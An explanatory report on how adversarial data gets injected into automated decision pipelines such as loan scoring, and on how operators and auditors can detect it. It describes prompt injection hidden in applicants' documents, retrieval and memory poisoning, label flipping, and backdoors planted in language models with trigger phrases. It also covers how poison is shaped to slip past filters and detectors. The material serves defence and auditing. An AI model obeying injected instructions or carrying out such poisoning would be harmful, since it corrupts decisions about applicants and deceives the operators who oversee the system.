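# Detecting injected adversarial data in automated decision pipelines, and what it means for auditing

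## What an automated decision pipeline is and where data can be injected

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of steps, from data collection to a decision about a person or case, in which a model does some or all of the judging. Employers use such pipelines to screen job applicants, banks to score loans, and payment firms to flag fraud. Much of the data comes from outside the organisation, often from people who want a particular decision. Injected data is data that someone adds to a pipeline to change its decisions.

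The field that studies such attacks, adversarial machine learning, grew out of computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) later used loan assessment as one of three test domains in what it describes as the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) still counts deliberate input manipulation among the under-addressed risks of credit scoring.

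### A lender as the running example

A lender might receive 10,000 loan applications a month. Each applicant fills in a form, uploads payslips and bank statements, and takes a selfie to match an identity card. Software extracts the text from the documents. A language model reads that text, looks up reference material (the employer's website and the lender's rules) and writes a short case summary with a few figures. A separate scoring model, which the lender retrains every quarter on the outcomes of past loans, uses the figures to estimate the chance of repayment. The lender approves applications that score above a cut-off. In this example the lender is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the decision system and that an auditor examines.

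*Proptech Rides to the Fight Against AI-Driven Rental and Mortgage Fraud* (Russo, 2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Cotality that 1 in 118 mortgage applications shows signs of fraud. At that rate, the lender would receive about 85 such applications a month. The figure is only a rough guide, because it covers every kind of application fraud, including kinds that don't involve fooling a model.

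### Poisoning, decision-time manipulation and ordinary trouble

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the edition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently lists as final, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage matters most to someone looking for injected data. Poisoning is injection into the data a model learns from. Decision-time manipulation is injection into the input or stored reference material that a finished model reads when it decides. NIST calls decision-time manipulation "evasion" when the target is a predictive model, such as the lender's scorer, and "indirect prompt injection" when a third party plants text for a generative model, such as the lender's document reader.

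A doctored payslip alters one decision, but a poisoned scoring model can alter thousands and keeps doing so until the lender retrains it without the bad records.

The taxonomy groups attacks by goal into those on availability (making the system useless), integrity (changing its outputs to suit the attacker's aim) and privacy (extracting information). It adds a fourth category, misuse, for generative systems. Most injection into a loan pipeline is an attack on integrity.

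Honest errors and natural changes in the data are not attacks. An applicant may type an extra zero, or the extraction software may misread a 3 as an 8. A recession may increase defaults among people who would have repaid two years earlier, a change that statisticians call drift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their scope. A lender can't exclude them so easily, because the same wrong income figure may be a mistake or a lie, depending on the intent of whoever entered it. Attackers can also exploit drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that engineers retrain on new operating data as signals drift. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can train the detector to ignore a later attack.

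### Where an outsider can write

Uploaded documents offer the most opportunities to inject data, because every applicant has to send some. The extracted text goes into the language model's prompt, which is the text the model receives. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approval by language models, prints prompts that ask for a judgement of Y or N in a sentence or two, followed by the word "Profile" and the applicant's data. The model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's data as one text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to combining instructions and data in one channel, and compare the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text from a web form runs as a command.

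An applicant can exploit the channel in two ways. Instruction injection is text that tells the model what to do, such as to rate the applicant highly. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a CV containing an instruction that the candidate can print in white on a white page, so that no recruiter sees it. Data injection is planted content that contains no instruction, such as a hidden list of skills or, in the lender's case, a hidden line about a second salary. Text extraction makes both easier because it discards the page's formatting. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that the evidence against trusting a passage may be in the file's layout, font or object structure, none of which reaches the model. The same exposure exists wherever applicants write their own case. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), for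 example, treats the grant application as the document that the adversary controls.

A plainly forged payslip counts as injected data too, although it would fool a human clerk just as well.

The next place where data can be injected is a camera or sensor feed, such as the lender's selfie check. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits.

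Retrieved pages are less visible because the applicant never submits them. If the language model looks up an employer's website, whoever controls that website can influence the decision. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes an attack in which the adversary edits documents that a system retrieves while it is in use. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the paper argues that this makes it easier to mount and harder to trace than poisoning. Stored memory is similarly vulnerable in systems that keep notes from one task for use in the next. If the lender's document reader saved the note "statements from this bank need no second check" after reading a planted sentence, the note would affect decisions about later applicants who had never seen that sentence.

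The remaining injection points are in the training data. A lender may train on records from outside, such as a set of past loans it buys or downloads to supplement its own. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attack on research data that requires no access to the victim. The adversary downloads a public dataset, alters it to favour a conclusion, uploads it again and waits for someone else's AI system to fetch it.

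*Adversarial Bias* (2025) studies naive Bayes, a simple model that scores cases by counting how often features and outcomes occur together. It proves that each added record raises the score of its own outcome for matching cases and never raises the score of the opposite outcome. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans, of which borrowers repaid 800. Only six went to one small postcode, where four borrowers repaid and two defaulted. A model that counts outcomes by postcode estimates a 67% chance of repayment there. If someone adds 20 invented records of repaid loans from that postcode, the estimate rises to 92% (24 of 26), while the overall repayment rate moves only from 80% to 80.4%. The paper uses added records in this way to make a model treat groups unequally.

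Labels are the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". An attacker who can change them can corrupt the training data without inventing any borrowers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes attackers flipping default labels on chosen profiles so that the model approves risky loans or refuses sound ones. The survey also cites an experiment in which flipping 10% of labels raised losses by more than 130%, but it tested forecasts of stock and futures prices, so the figure should not be applied to lending.

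Bought or downloaded models can arrive already compromised. The lender almost certainly did not train its own language model. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can build in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, pattern or topic, called the trigger. Backdoors can survive further training by the buyer, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues review. A backdoor involves both stages of attack, since someone has to plant it before deployment and someone has to present the trigger afterwards, perhaps as an odd phrase in a cover letter.

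The last place to inject data is outcome feedback, where the results of this quarter's loans help train next quarter's model. The lender learns whether a loan performs only if it approved the loan, so an outsider must first get a loan approved to inject data here. PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* describes invented borrowers, with fake employment records and plausible financial behaviour, who pass underwriting and vanish once the money arrives. Their defaults then enter the training data attached to profiles that look excellent, which may hurt honest people with similar profiles. Injected data can also help applicants. In a case study in *POTs* (2018), a collective submits extra loan applications, chosen so that the retrained model stops refusing creditworthy people who have little money in the bank. The design assumes that the collective can see the training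 data and obtain retrained models, which few real groups of applicants could do.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to mount. The real-world cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, none of which is a lender's system. The attackers relied on the fact that all three systems kept learning from new submissions after release. A model retrained quarterly also learns from new submissions, but less often.

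### Who injects, and why

Applicants are the largest group and mostly the least sophisticated. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) mentions a web search that found over 50,000 sites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Much of that advice is legitimate. Someone who pays off a card before applying has changed the facts, so the data remain true. Altered paperwork, however, can make the data false. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* reports a survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, of whom 18% had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. The survey did not separate truthful documents from false ones, so it cannot fully support the headline.

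The table lists the attackers the lender has to consider, based on each party's position in the pipeline. One person may hold two positions, as when a fraudster pays an employee.

| Who | Usual aim | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Approval, or a better rate | The form, the decision, sometimes a reason or an online quote | Their own form, documents and images |
| Fraudster | Money from loans nobody will repay | Which of many attempts succeed | Many applications and, through approved loans, outcome records |
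| Competitor | A rival that lends badly or loses its reputation | Public rates and quote tools | Public datasets, web pages, applications through proxies |
| Insider | A bribe, a favour, a grudge | Internal records and rules, perhaps the detector | Labels, training records, reference files, stored memory |
| Supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Sabotage, or a way in to sell or use later | The product it delivers, usually little of the lender's own data | The model, its code or a purchased dataset, before delivery |

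Attackers can target a pipeline better when they can see more of how it works. An online quote tool gives them what NIST calls query access, because they can submit variations and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent attack methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to get past a classifier. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which the evasive pages relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and shapes the data to pass it, is harder to defend against, and an insider is well placed to become one.

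### What an audit is and what an auditor may see

An algorithm audit, as *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) uses the term, is an evaluation of an algorithmic system for accountability purposes. The operator's own staff carry out first-party, or internal, audits, contractors hired by the operator carry out second-party audits, and independent bodies carry out third-party audits. Internal audits serve mainly to improve quality and check compliance, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders tend not to regard them as credible or independent. A regulatory audit is one that a public authority conducts or requires. *Access Denied* observes that data protection authorities may have the power to conduct audits but can lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways.

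The terms for an auditor's level of access are not fully settled. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and examine outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, logs and documentation.

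*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data as separate from white-box access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes them in it. The latter defines grey-box access as having logs, prompts and retrieval stores but not the model's weights. Access to training data matters in a search for injected data because an auditor who has all the weights of the lender's scoring model but none of its training records cannot look for the 20 invented loans. An audit report should therefore list each item the auditor had.

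Internal auditors also have limited access. The lender's own team can inspect the scoring model but has only grey-box access, in the forensic sense, to a language model it rents. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete visibility. Outsiders usually see the least, and the operator mostly sets the terms of their access. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that removing detail from individual records or anonymising them before sharing them could sharply increase the auditor's errors, even in simple comparisons of outcomes between groups.

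### How to read a detector's results

Operators and auditors rely on detectors, which give each item a suspicion score and flag items that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of injected items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are injected.

Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications contain injected data, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 injected applications and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six of the flagged applicants are wrongly suspected. On a test set with equal numbers of injected and clean applications, the same detector would reach a precision of about 95%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common injection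 was in the data used to calculate it. The lender can calculate recall only where it knows which items are injected, usually in a test set where someone planted them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates injected from clean applications across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen injected application gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but the lender has to choose a threshold that its staff can keep up with. If they can review only about 100 wrongly flagged applications a month, the false positive rate must stay near 1%, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at that rate.

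## Why injected data is hard to spot

At a false positive rate near 1%, the lender's staff can keep up with the flagged applications, but perhaps half of the applicants they investigate are honest. That share depends largely on how rare injection is.

### Rarity

Let π be the share of items that are injected, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N items, Nπ are injected, and the detector flags rNπ of them. The other N(1 − π) are clean, and the detector flags fN(1 − π) of those. Dividing the flagged injected items by all flagged items gives the precision, and N cancels:

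precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose the lender buys a better detector than the one in the earlier example, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 100 of the 10,000 monthly files contain injected data, the detector flags 95 of them along with 198 clean files, so precision is 32%. If only 10 files contain injected data, the same detector flags nine or ten of them and about 200 clean files, so precision falls to about 4.5%.

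| Injected files in 10,000 | Precision at a 2% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 91% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9% |

Better recall would barely increase the chance that a flagged file is injected. The odds that a flagged file is injected equal the odds before flagging, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f, where π is the share of files that are injected, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, r/f is 47.5. Perfect recall would raise it only to 50, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 950.

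A further check on the flagged files again multiplies the odds that a file it flags was injected, provided its mistakes are independent of the detector's. With 10 injected files, an independent check with the same error rates would raise precision from 4.5% to about 69%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because an honest applicant with an unusual file, such as a freelance translator paid in three currencies, may well be flagged by both.

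Rarity also makes it hard to estimate how many files are injected. Suppose the lender picks n files at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds nothing. If a share p of all files were injected, the chance of n clean checks would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks the bound is 1%, so the month's 10,000 files could still include 100 injected ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or 10 files, takes 3,000 clean checks.

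The rule holds only if files are selected at random and reviewers recognise every injected file they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies to the whole pool, while the harm may be concentrated in a small part of it. In the postcode example, the 20 invented loans make up about 2% of the 1,020 training records, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in eight. They make up 20 of the 26 records for that postcode, so an auditor who sampled by postcode would almost certainly draw some, but would still have to recognise them as invented.

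### Small doses

Injected data can be rare because attackers may not need much of it. Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic volume of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In half of the runs, each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more text. In the rest, the two smallest models received half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

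Anthropic describes poisoned documents that each opened with an excerpt from a normal document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when it encounters the phrase. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable token by token, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

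The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training set. By the rule of three, someone would have to check nearly 1.9 million random passages of equal length and find them all clean to rule out a share that small.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. They add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't train the model against the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning is the case closest to what a lender does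 when it adapts a bought model to its own documents.

However, the study covered only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, so its results may not apply to more complex ones, such as approving loans. It also did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of its experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any documents into the training data, regardless of how many are needed.

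Later work supports the focus on the number of poisoned examples but gives no reason to treat 250 as a general figure. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, used only 3 to 50 poisoned examples, and the larger of its two models needed fewer. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed in one study and on the choice of examples in the other, so a lender can't treat any particular count as safe.

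Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, could survive clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The model had to run an attacker's command, which is more demanding than producing gibberish. The effect weakened sharply as the amount of poisoned data fell. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the trigger worked on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run.

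Poisoning can also work without a trigger, by planting false statements. Alber and colleagues tested this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. NYU Langone, the team's own institution, describes a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, using AI-generated medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. TechSpot quotes the team's finding that the poisoned models performed comparably to clean ones on all five medical benchmarks.

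According to the review, the harmful completions came in response to adversarial prompts, so the increase in ordinary use may differ. The study also reported the dose as a share of the data, so it is unclear whether a fixed number of articles would do the same damage to a larger model. Alber's team built a partial remedy, a program that compares a model's output with a store of verified medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the test material, with a precision of 81.3%. A lender has no comparable store of verified facts about its applicants.

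*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a weaker effect at the same dose, 0.001% of tokens. The experiment added comments to public discussions to make models favour one name over another. A 65-million-parameter model chose the promoted name 58.3% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model. After training to follow instructions, the gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points. Models about ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15% of the effect after that training. Larger models were therefore less affected, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, possibly because ordinary instruction data corrects a general preference but seldom changes a response to a rare trigger.

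Measurements of overall accuracy, which an operator probably makes already, also tend to miss small doses. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that under smooth conditions the decline in a model's overall quality is generally proportional to ε², where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore cuts the decline to a hundredth. This happens because training on clean data brings the model to a point where small changes in its parameters barely affect its quality.

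In their own training runs, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so ε² is not a general rule for real language models. General quality still depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, while backdoors seem to depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents. In a large training set, an attacker can supply enough documents to create a backdoor while keeping the poisoned share too small to change an accuracy figure.

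### Plausible content

Most data checks look for values that are missing, malformed or out of range, and an injected value can pass all of them. Even when a lender knows that a value is wrong, it may not be able to tell whether someone falsified it. Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, illustrate the problem with census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They altered three records:

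- Swapping two digits in a man's capital gains, from 2,635 to 6,235, moved him above the line.
- Changing another man's occupation from protective services to tech support did the same.
- Giving a high-school graduate a doctorate and a different country left the prediction unchanged.

Neither the size of an error nor its effect on the decision proves intent. The swapped digits look like a typing mistake and the new occupation looks deliberate, but either impression could be wrong. The doctorate could be a lie that didn't work.

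A detector normally learns from labelled examples, but real datasets have no labels for intent because applicants don't record their motives. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues propose combining indirect clues into a score between 0 and 1. The clues include whether the error helps the applicant, how unusual the value is, whether it agrees with duplicate records, and whether a tiny change has a large effect on the decision. It also matters who could have made the change. An applicant can type in any income or job title but can't set a credit score that the lender imports, so an error in the credit score more likely comes from the pipeline.

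The proposal is a research plan with no results yet. Its planned tests use simulated manipulation, which may not resemble what applicants do. The proposal also warns of false positives in settings such as credit approval.

People may also alter data deliberately for reasons other than fraud. The same paper includes people who hide their ethnicity because they fear discrimination, and people who enter a placeholder value to protect their privacy. A lender that treated all intentional errors as attacks would punish them too. Intent also affects how a lender should correct an error. It might replace a random error with a typical value, but it should replace a deliberately misreported income with a plausible lower one, since the applicant probably overstated it.

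Injected data can even be true. Suppose the 20 loans added to the small postcode were real loans from another lender, which someone chose because the borrowers had repaid. Each would match a real bank statement, yet the model's estimate for the postcode would still rise from 67% to 92%. Checking each record can't reveal the problem, because the records are accurate and only the selection is biased. The lender would have to compare the 20 loans with the full set they came from.

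### Adaptation by the attacker

A detector's measured recall applies to the injections in its test set, and attackers can send different ones. If a detector independently catches each attempt with 95% probability, a fraudster has a 64% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. Real attempts are not independent, because a fraudster can learn from each rejection and should then do better than this. An insider who knows the threshold may need only one attempt. An ordinary applicant, who gets one decision and perhaps no reason for it, has far less opportunity to adapt.

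Adaptation also distorts what the lender learns from experience, because its records of confirmed injection contain mostly the attempts it caught. If the lender retrains the detector on those records and tests it on similar ones, measured recall will rise whether or not the detector has improved against the attempts that got through.

Injected data is hardest to spot when the attacker imitates honest data. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues concede that someone with full knowledge of the system and its usual errors can make a manipulation look like ordinary noise, which defeats most of their clues. In language-model training, Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison formatted as conspicuous sample conversations, and it gives a filter less to recognise. They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a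 filter with 95% recall fails against an attacker who plants 5,000, because it misses 250 of them.

Attackers face constraints too. A false income has to be high enough to change the decision, and altering the data to remove one sign of tampering may create another. *SilentCall* shows a similar trade-off in training data. Clean examples teach the model to misbehave only when the backdoor's trigger is present. With too few of them relative to the poisoned examples, the model also misbehaves without the trigger and becomes easy to catch.

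Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker commits to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. That advantage barely helps a lender that rents its language model and never sees the training data. At decision time the order is usually reversed, because the lender installs its detector before the applicant prepares the file.

### Delay between injection and effect

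Poisoning usually takes effect long after the injection. A fraudster might take out a loan in January under an invented identity and stop paying in June. In October the lender retrains its scoring model on that default, and the model starts giving lower scores to honest people with similar profiles. If one of them is refused a loan and complains in December, staff will find nothing wrong with that person's application, because the record that caused the refusal is the fraudster's loan from January.

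A backdoor can stay unnoticed for longer, and may not even respond to its trigger during part of training. In Anthropic's experiments, models whose training data included 250 poisoned documents showed almost no sign of the backdoor in the first half of training, after which the effect rose steeply. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. A buyer who tests a pretrained model and then fine-tunes it, even on trustworthy data, therefore has to test it again.

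Poisoned data can also accumulate. Suppose the lender fine-tunes its document reader every quarter on a growing archive, an attacker adds 60 poisoned documents each time, and the backdoor needs 250 to work. The first four models would pass a test that uses the correct trigger. The fifth, trained on 300, could fail it, even though the latest batch contained no more poisoned documents than the earlier ones.

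*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that staff in health systems can mistake a defect from training for an attack on the running system. If an odd phrase in a cover letter activates a backdoor, the lender may likewise treat the letter as an ordinary instruction injection and block the phrase. The backdoor is still in the model and may respond to a variant of the phrase that the block doesn't cover.

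### Crude injections

Crude injections may still be detectable despite these difficulties, because they often have a feature that clean files almost never have, such as white text on a white page or a payslip identical to another applicant's except for the name. A check for such a feature can have a very low false positive rate. Suppose it catches only half of the 10 injected files in 10,000 but flags just one clean file in 10,000. It would produce about five true alarms and one false one, a precision of 83%, compared with 4.5% for the general detector with 95% recall.

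The same caution applies to the 250-document result. The poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens in a row, which a filter for unintelligible text might well remove. Souly and colleagues left the study of such filters to future work. Their result shows how few poisoned documents can affect a model once they are in the training set, but not that documents this crude would get past a developer who screens for them.

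## Screening training data for poisoned records

Training data is easier to screen than live applications because the lender has all the records in one place before each quarterly retraining and no applicant is waiting for a decision. The lender can run the same sequence of checks on the past loans used to train the scoring model and the example documents used to adapt a document reader, starting with the checks that take the least work.

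1. Check the sources and labels. The lender lists who supplied each batch, who could have edited it and how each record got its label. It then compares a sample of labels with evidence outside the supplier's control, such as its own ledger of repayments.
2. Look for duplicates and sudden changes. The lender counts records by source, postcode, employer and outcome, and compares the counts with earlier quarters. Twenty new loans from a postcode that previously had six would stand out, even if each record looks ordinary.
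3. Score the remaining records by how unusual they look inside the model, or by how strongly they affect it.
4. Review the highest-scoring records by hand, mixed with some random ones so that reviewers don't assume every record is suspect.
5. Retrain the model without the records that the reviewers reject.
6. Compare the old and new models on a fixed set of applications, decision by decision.

The comparison needs a control, because removing any records changes a model slightly. The lender should train a third model after removing the same number of records at random. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a poisoned set of images and captions in *TraceGuard*. The attack still worked in more than 87% of attempts after random removal, but in only about 4% after their filter removed the same number of records. If the lender's filtered model behaves like its control, either the data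 was clean or the filter missed the poison.

Most research concerns the third step. The lender usually has to train a model on the suspect data before it can calculate the scores, so poisoned records can distort the scores used to detect them.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues proposed spectral signatures, one of the standard scoring methods, in 2018. A neural network converts each record into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, before making a decision. If a backdoor works, the network has learned to respond to something the poisoned records share, so their feature vectors may lie to one side of those of clean records with the same label.

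The method takes all the training records with one label, such as "repaid", and calculates their mean feature vector μ. It subtracts μ from each record's vector h, which centres the data on zero. It then finds v, the direction of length 1 in which the centred vectors vary most. Each record's score is its squared projection on v:

score = ((h − μ) · v)²

The lender removes the records with the highest scores.

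Suppose a class has four clean records, with feature vectors (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and two poisoned records, both at (4, 0). The mean is (1.33, 0). After centring, the squared horizontal distances add up to 21.3 and the squared vertical distances to 2.5, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is the horizontal axis. A record's score is its squared distance from the mean along that axis. Each clean record is 1.33 away and scores about 1.8, while each poisoned record is 2.67 away and scores about 7.1. Removing the two highest-scoring records therefore removes both poisoned records.

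Suppose the attacker's records are at (0.5, 0) instead. The mean moves to (0.17, 0), and the squared horizontal distances add up to only 0.33. The vertical total is still 2.5, so v now points along the vertical axis, where the poisoned records don't differ from the mean.

| Record | Score with the poisoned pair at (4, 0) | Score with the poisoned pair at (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1.8 each | 1 each |
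| Clean, (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) | 1.8 each | 0.25 each |
| Poisoned pair | 7.1 each | 0 each |

In the second case, removing the top two records deletes two clean ones and keeps both poisoned ones. The poisoned share of the class rises from a third to a half, so the lender would have done better not to filter.

With the poisoned pair at (d, 0), the horizontal total is 4d²/3, which exceeds 2.5 only when d is greater than about 1.37. A similar rule holds for larger datasets if the poisoned records sit close together, at a distance d from the clean average, in a direction where the clean records hardly vary. If ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ is the standard deviation of the clean records in the direction where they vary most, v points towards the poison only when εd² is greater than σ². In the earlier postcode example, where someone added 20 invented loans to 800 genuine repaid loans,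 the invented loans would have to lie more than 6.4 standard deviations from the clean average for the method to find them. Five invented loans would have to lie nearly 13 standard deviations away. Small doses are therefore harder for this method to detect, in addition to their effect on precision.

The method also only ranks records. Even a clean dataset has a top-ranked record, and the lender has to decide how many records to remove without knowing how many are poisoned.

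### Clusters, influence and single words

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues described in 2018, uses the same kind of feature vectors. It splits the records of each class into two groups of similar vectors and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect. In the example above, it separates the poisoned pair at (4, 0) from the four clean records. With the pair at (0.5, 0), the tightest split puts two neighbouring clean records in one group and the poisoned pair with the other two clean records, so the smaller group contains no poisoned records.

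Influence scores measure what a record did to the model instead of how it looks. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used them to protect language models that summarise documents. They planted misleading summaries in the fine-tuning data, some with the opposite sentiment to the document and others with toxic language, a false fact or a social bias. The defence first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data. For each training example it calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter its error on that example. It does the same for examples from a trusted validation set. The influence of a training example on a validation example is

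influence = −g(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(training)

where g is a gradient and H is a matrix that describes how the training error curves around the model's current parameters. A large positive or negative value means that giving the training example more weight would noticeably change the model's error on the validation example. H is too large to invert for a language model, so Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation. They averaged each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and kept the 20% with the largest absolute values.

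When 10% of the training data was poisoned, that top fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Influence alone had low precision. If the top fifth contains 80% of the poison, only 40% of the examples in it are poisoned. A second stage compared each candidate summary with its document, for instance by checking whether one was positive and the other negative, and raised precision to between 86% and 96%. A lender could similarly compare a case summary with the payslip it describes. For the scoring model, however, averaging influence over a whole validation set could hide a narrow attack. The 20 invented loans strongly affect applicants from one postcode but hardly anyone else, so the lender would also need to average influence separately by area.

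Token saliency measures the effect of single words on a model's output. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, December 2025) uses it to find poisoned records. The method first trains a small temporary model on a balanced part of the suspect data. For each example with a given label, it removes one word at a time and records how far the model's score for that label falls. It averages each word's falls across the examples that contain the word, and treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers. It then deletes every example with that label that contains one of those words and trains the final model on the rest. In the paper's tests, this took 19% to 32% longer than ordinary training.

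After filtering, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to about 67%. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, filtering cut the success rate in one model from 100% to 0%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the rate fell only from 99% to 67%, probably because a style is spread over many words. When the trigger was the word "fever" in a medical dataset, the rate in one model fell from 94% to 31%.

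The "fever" test also shows that an ordinary word can have high saliency because it is useful. "Salaried" might be such a word in a loan file, and deleting every repaid loan that contains it would remove good evidence. Afane and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who know it, leaving that to future work.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters against poisoned data with no visible sign of its purpose. The data made language models favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and asked them 50 questions, such as which country they liked best. They measured attack success as the share of answers that named the subject the data promoted.

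| Treatment of the training data | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data, random 10% removed (control) | 0.557 |
| Word-frequency filter without knowledge of the attack | 0.516 |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean version for comparison | 0.528 |
| Language-model filter without knowledge of the attack | 0.533 |
| Language-model filter given the target and the method | 0.477 |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 0.359 |
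| Clean data only | 0.0025 |

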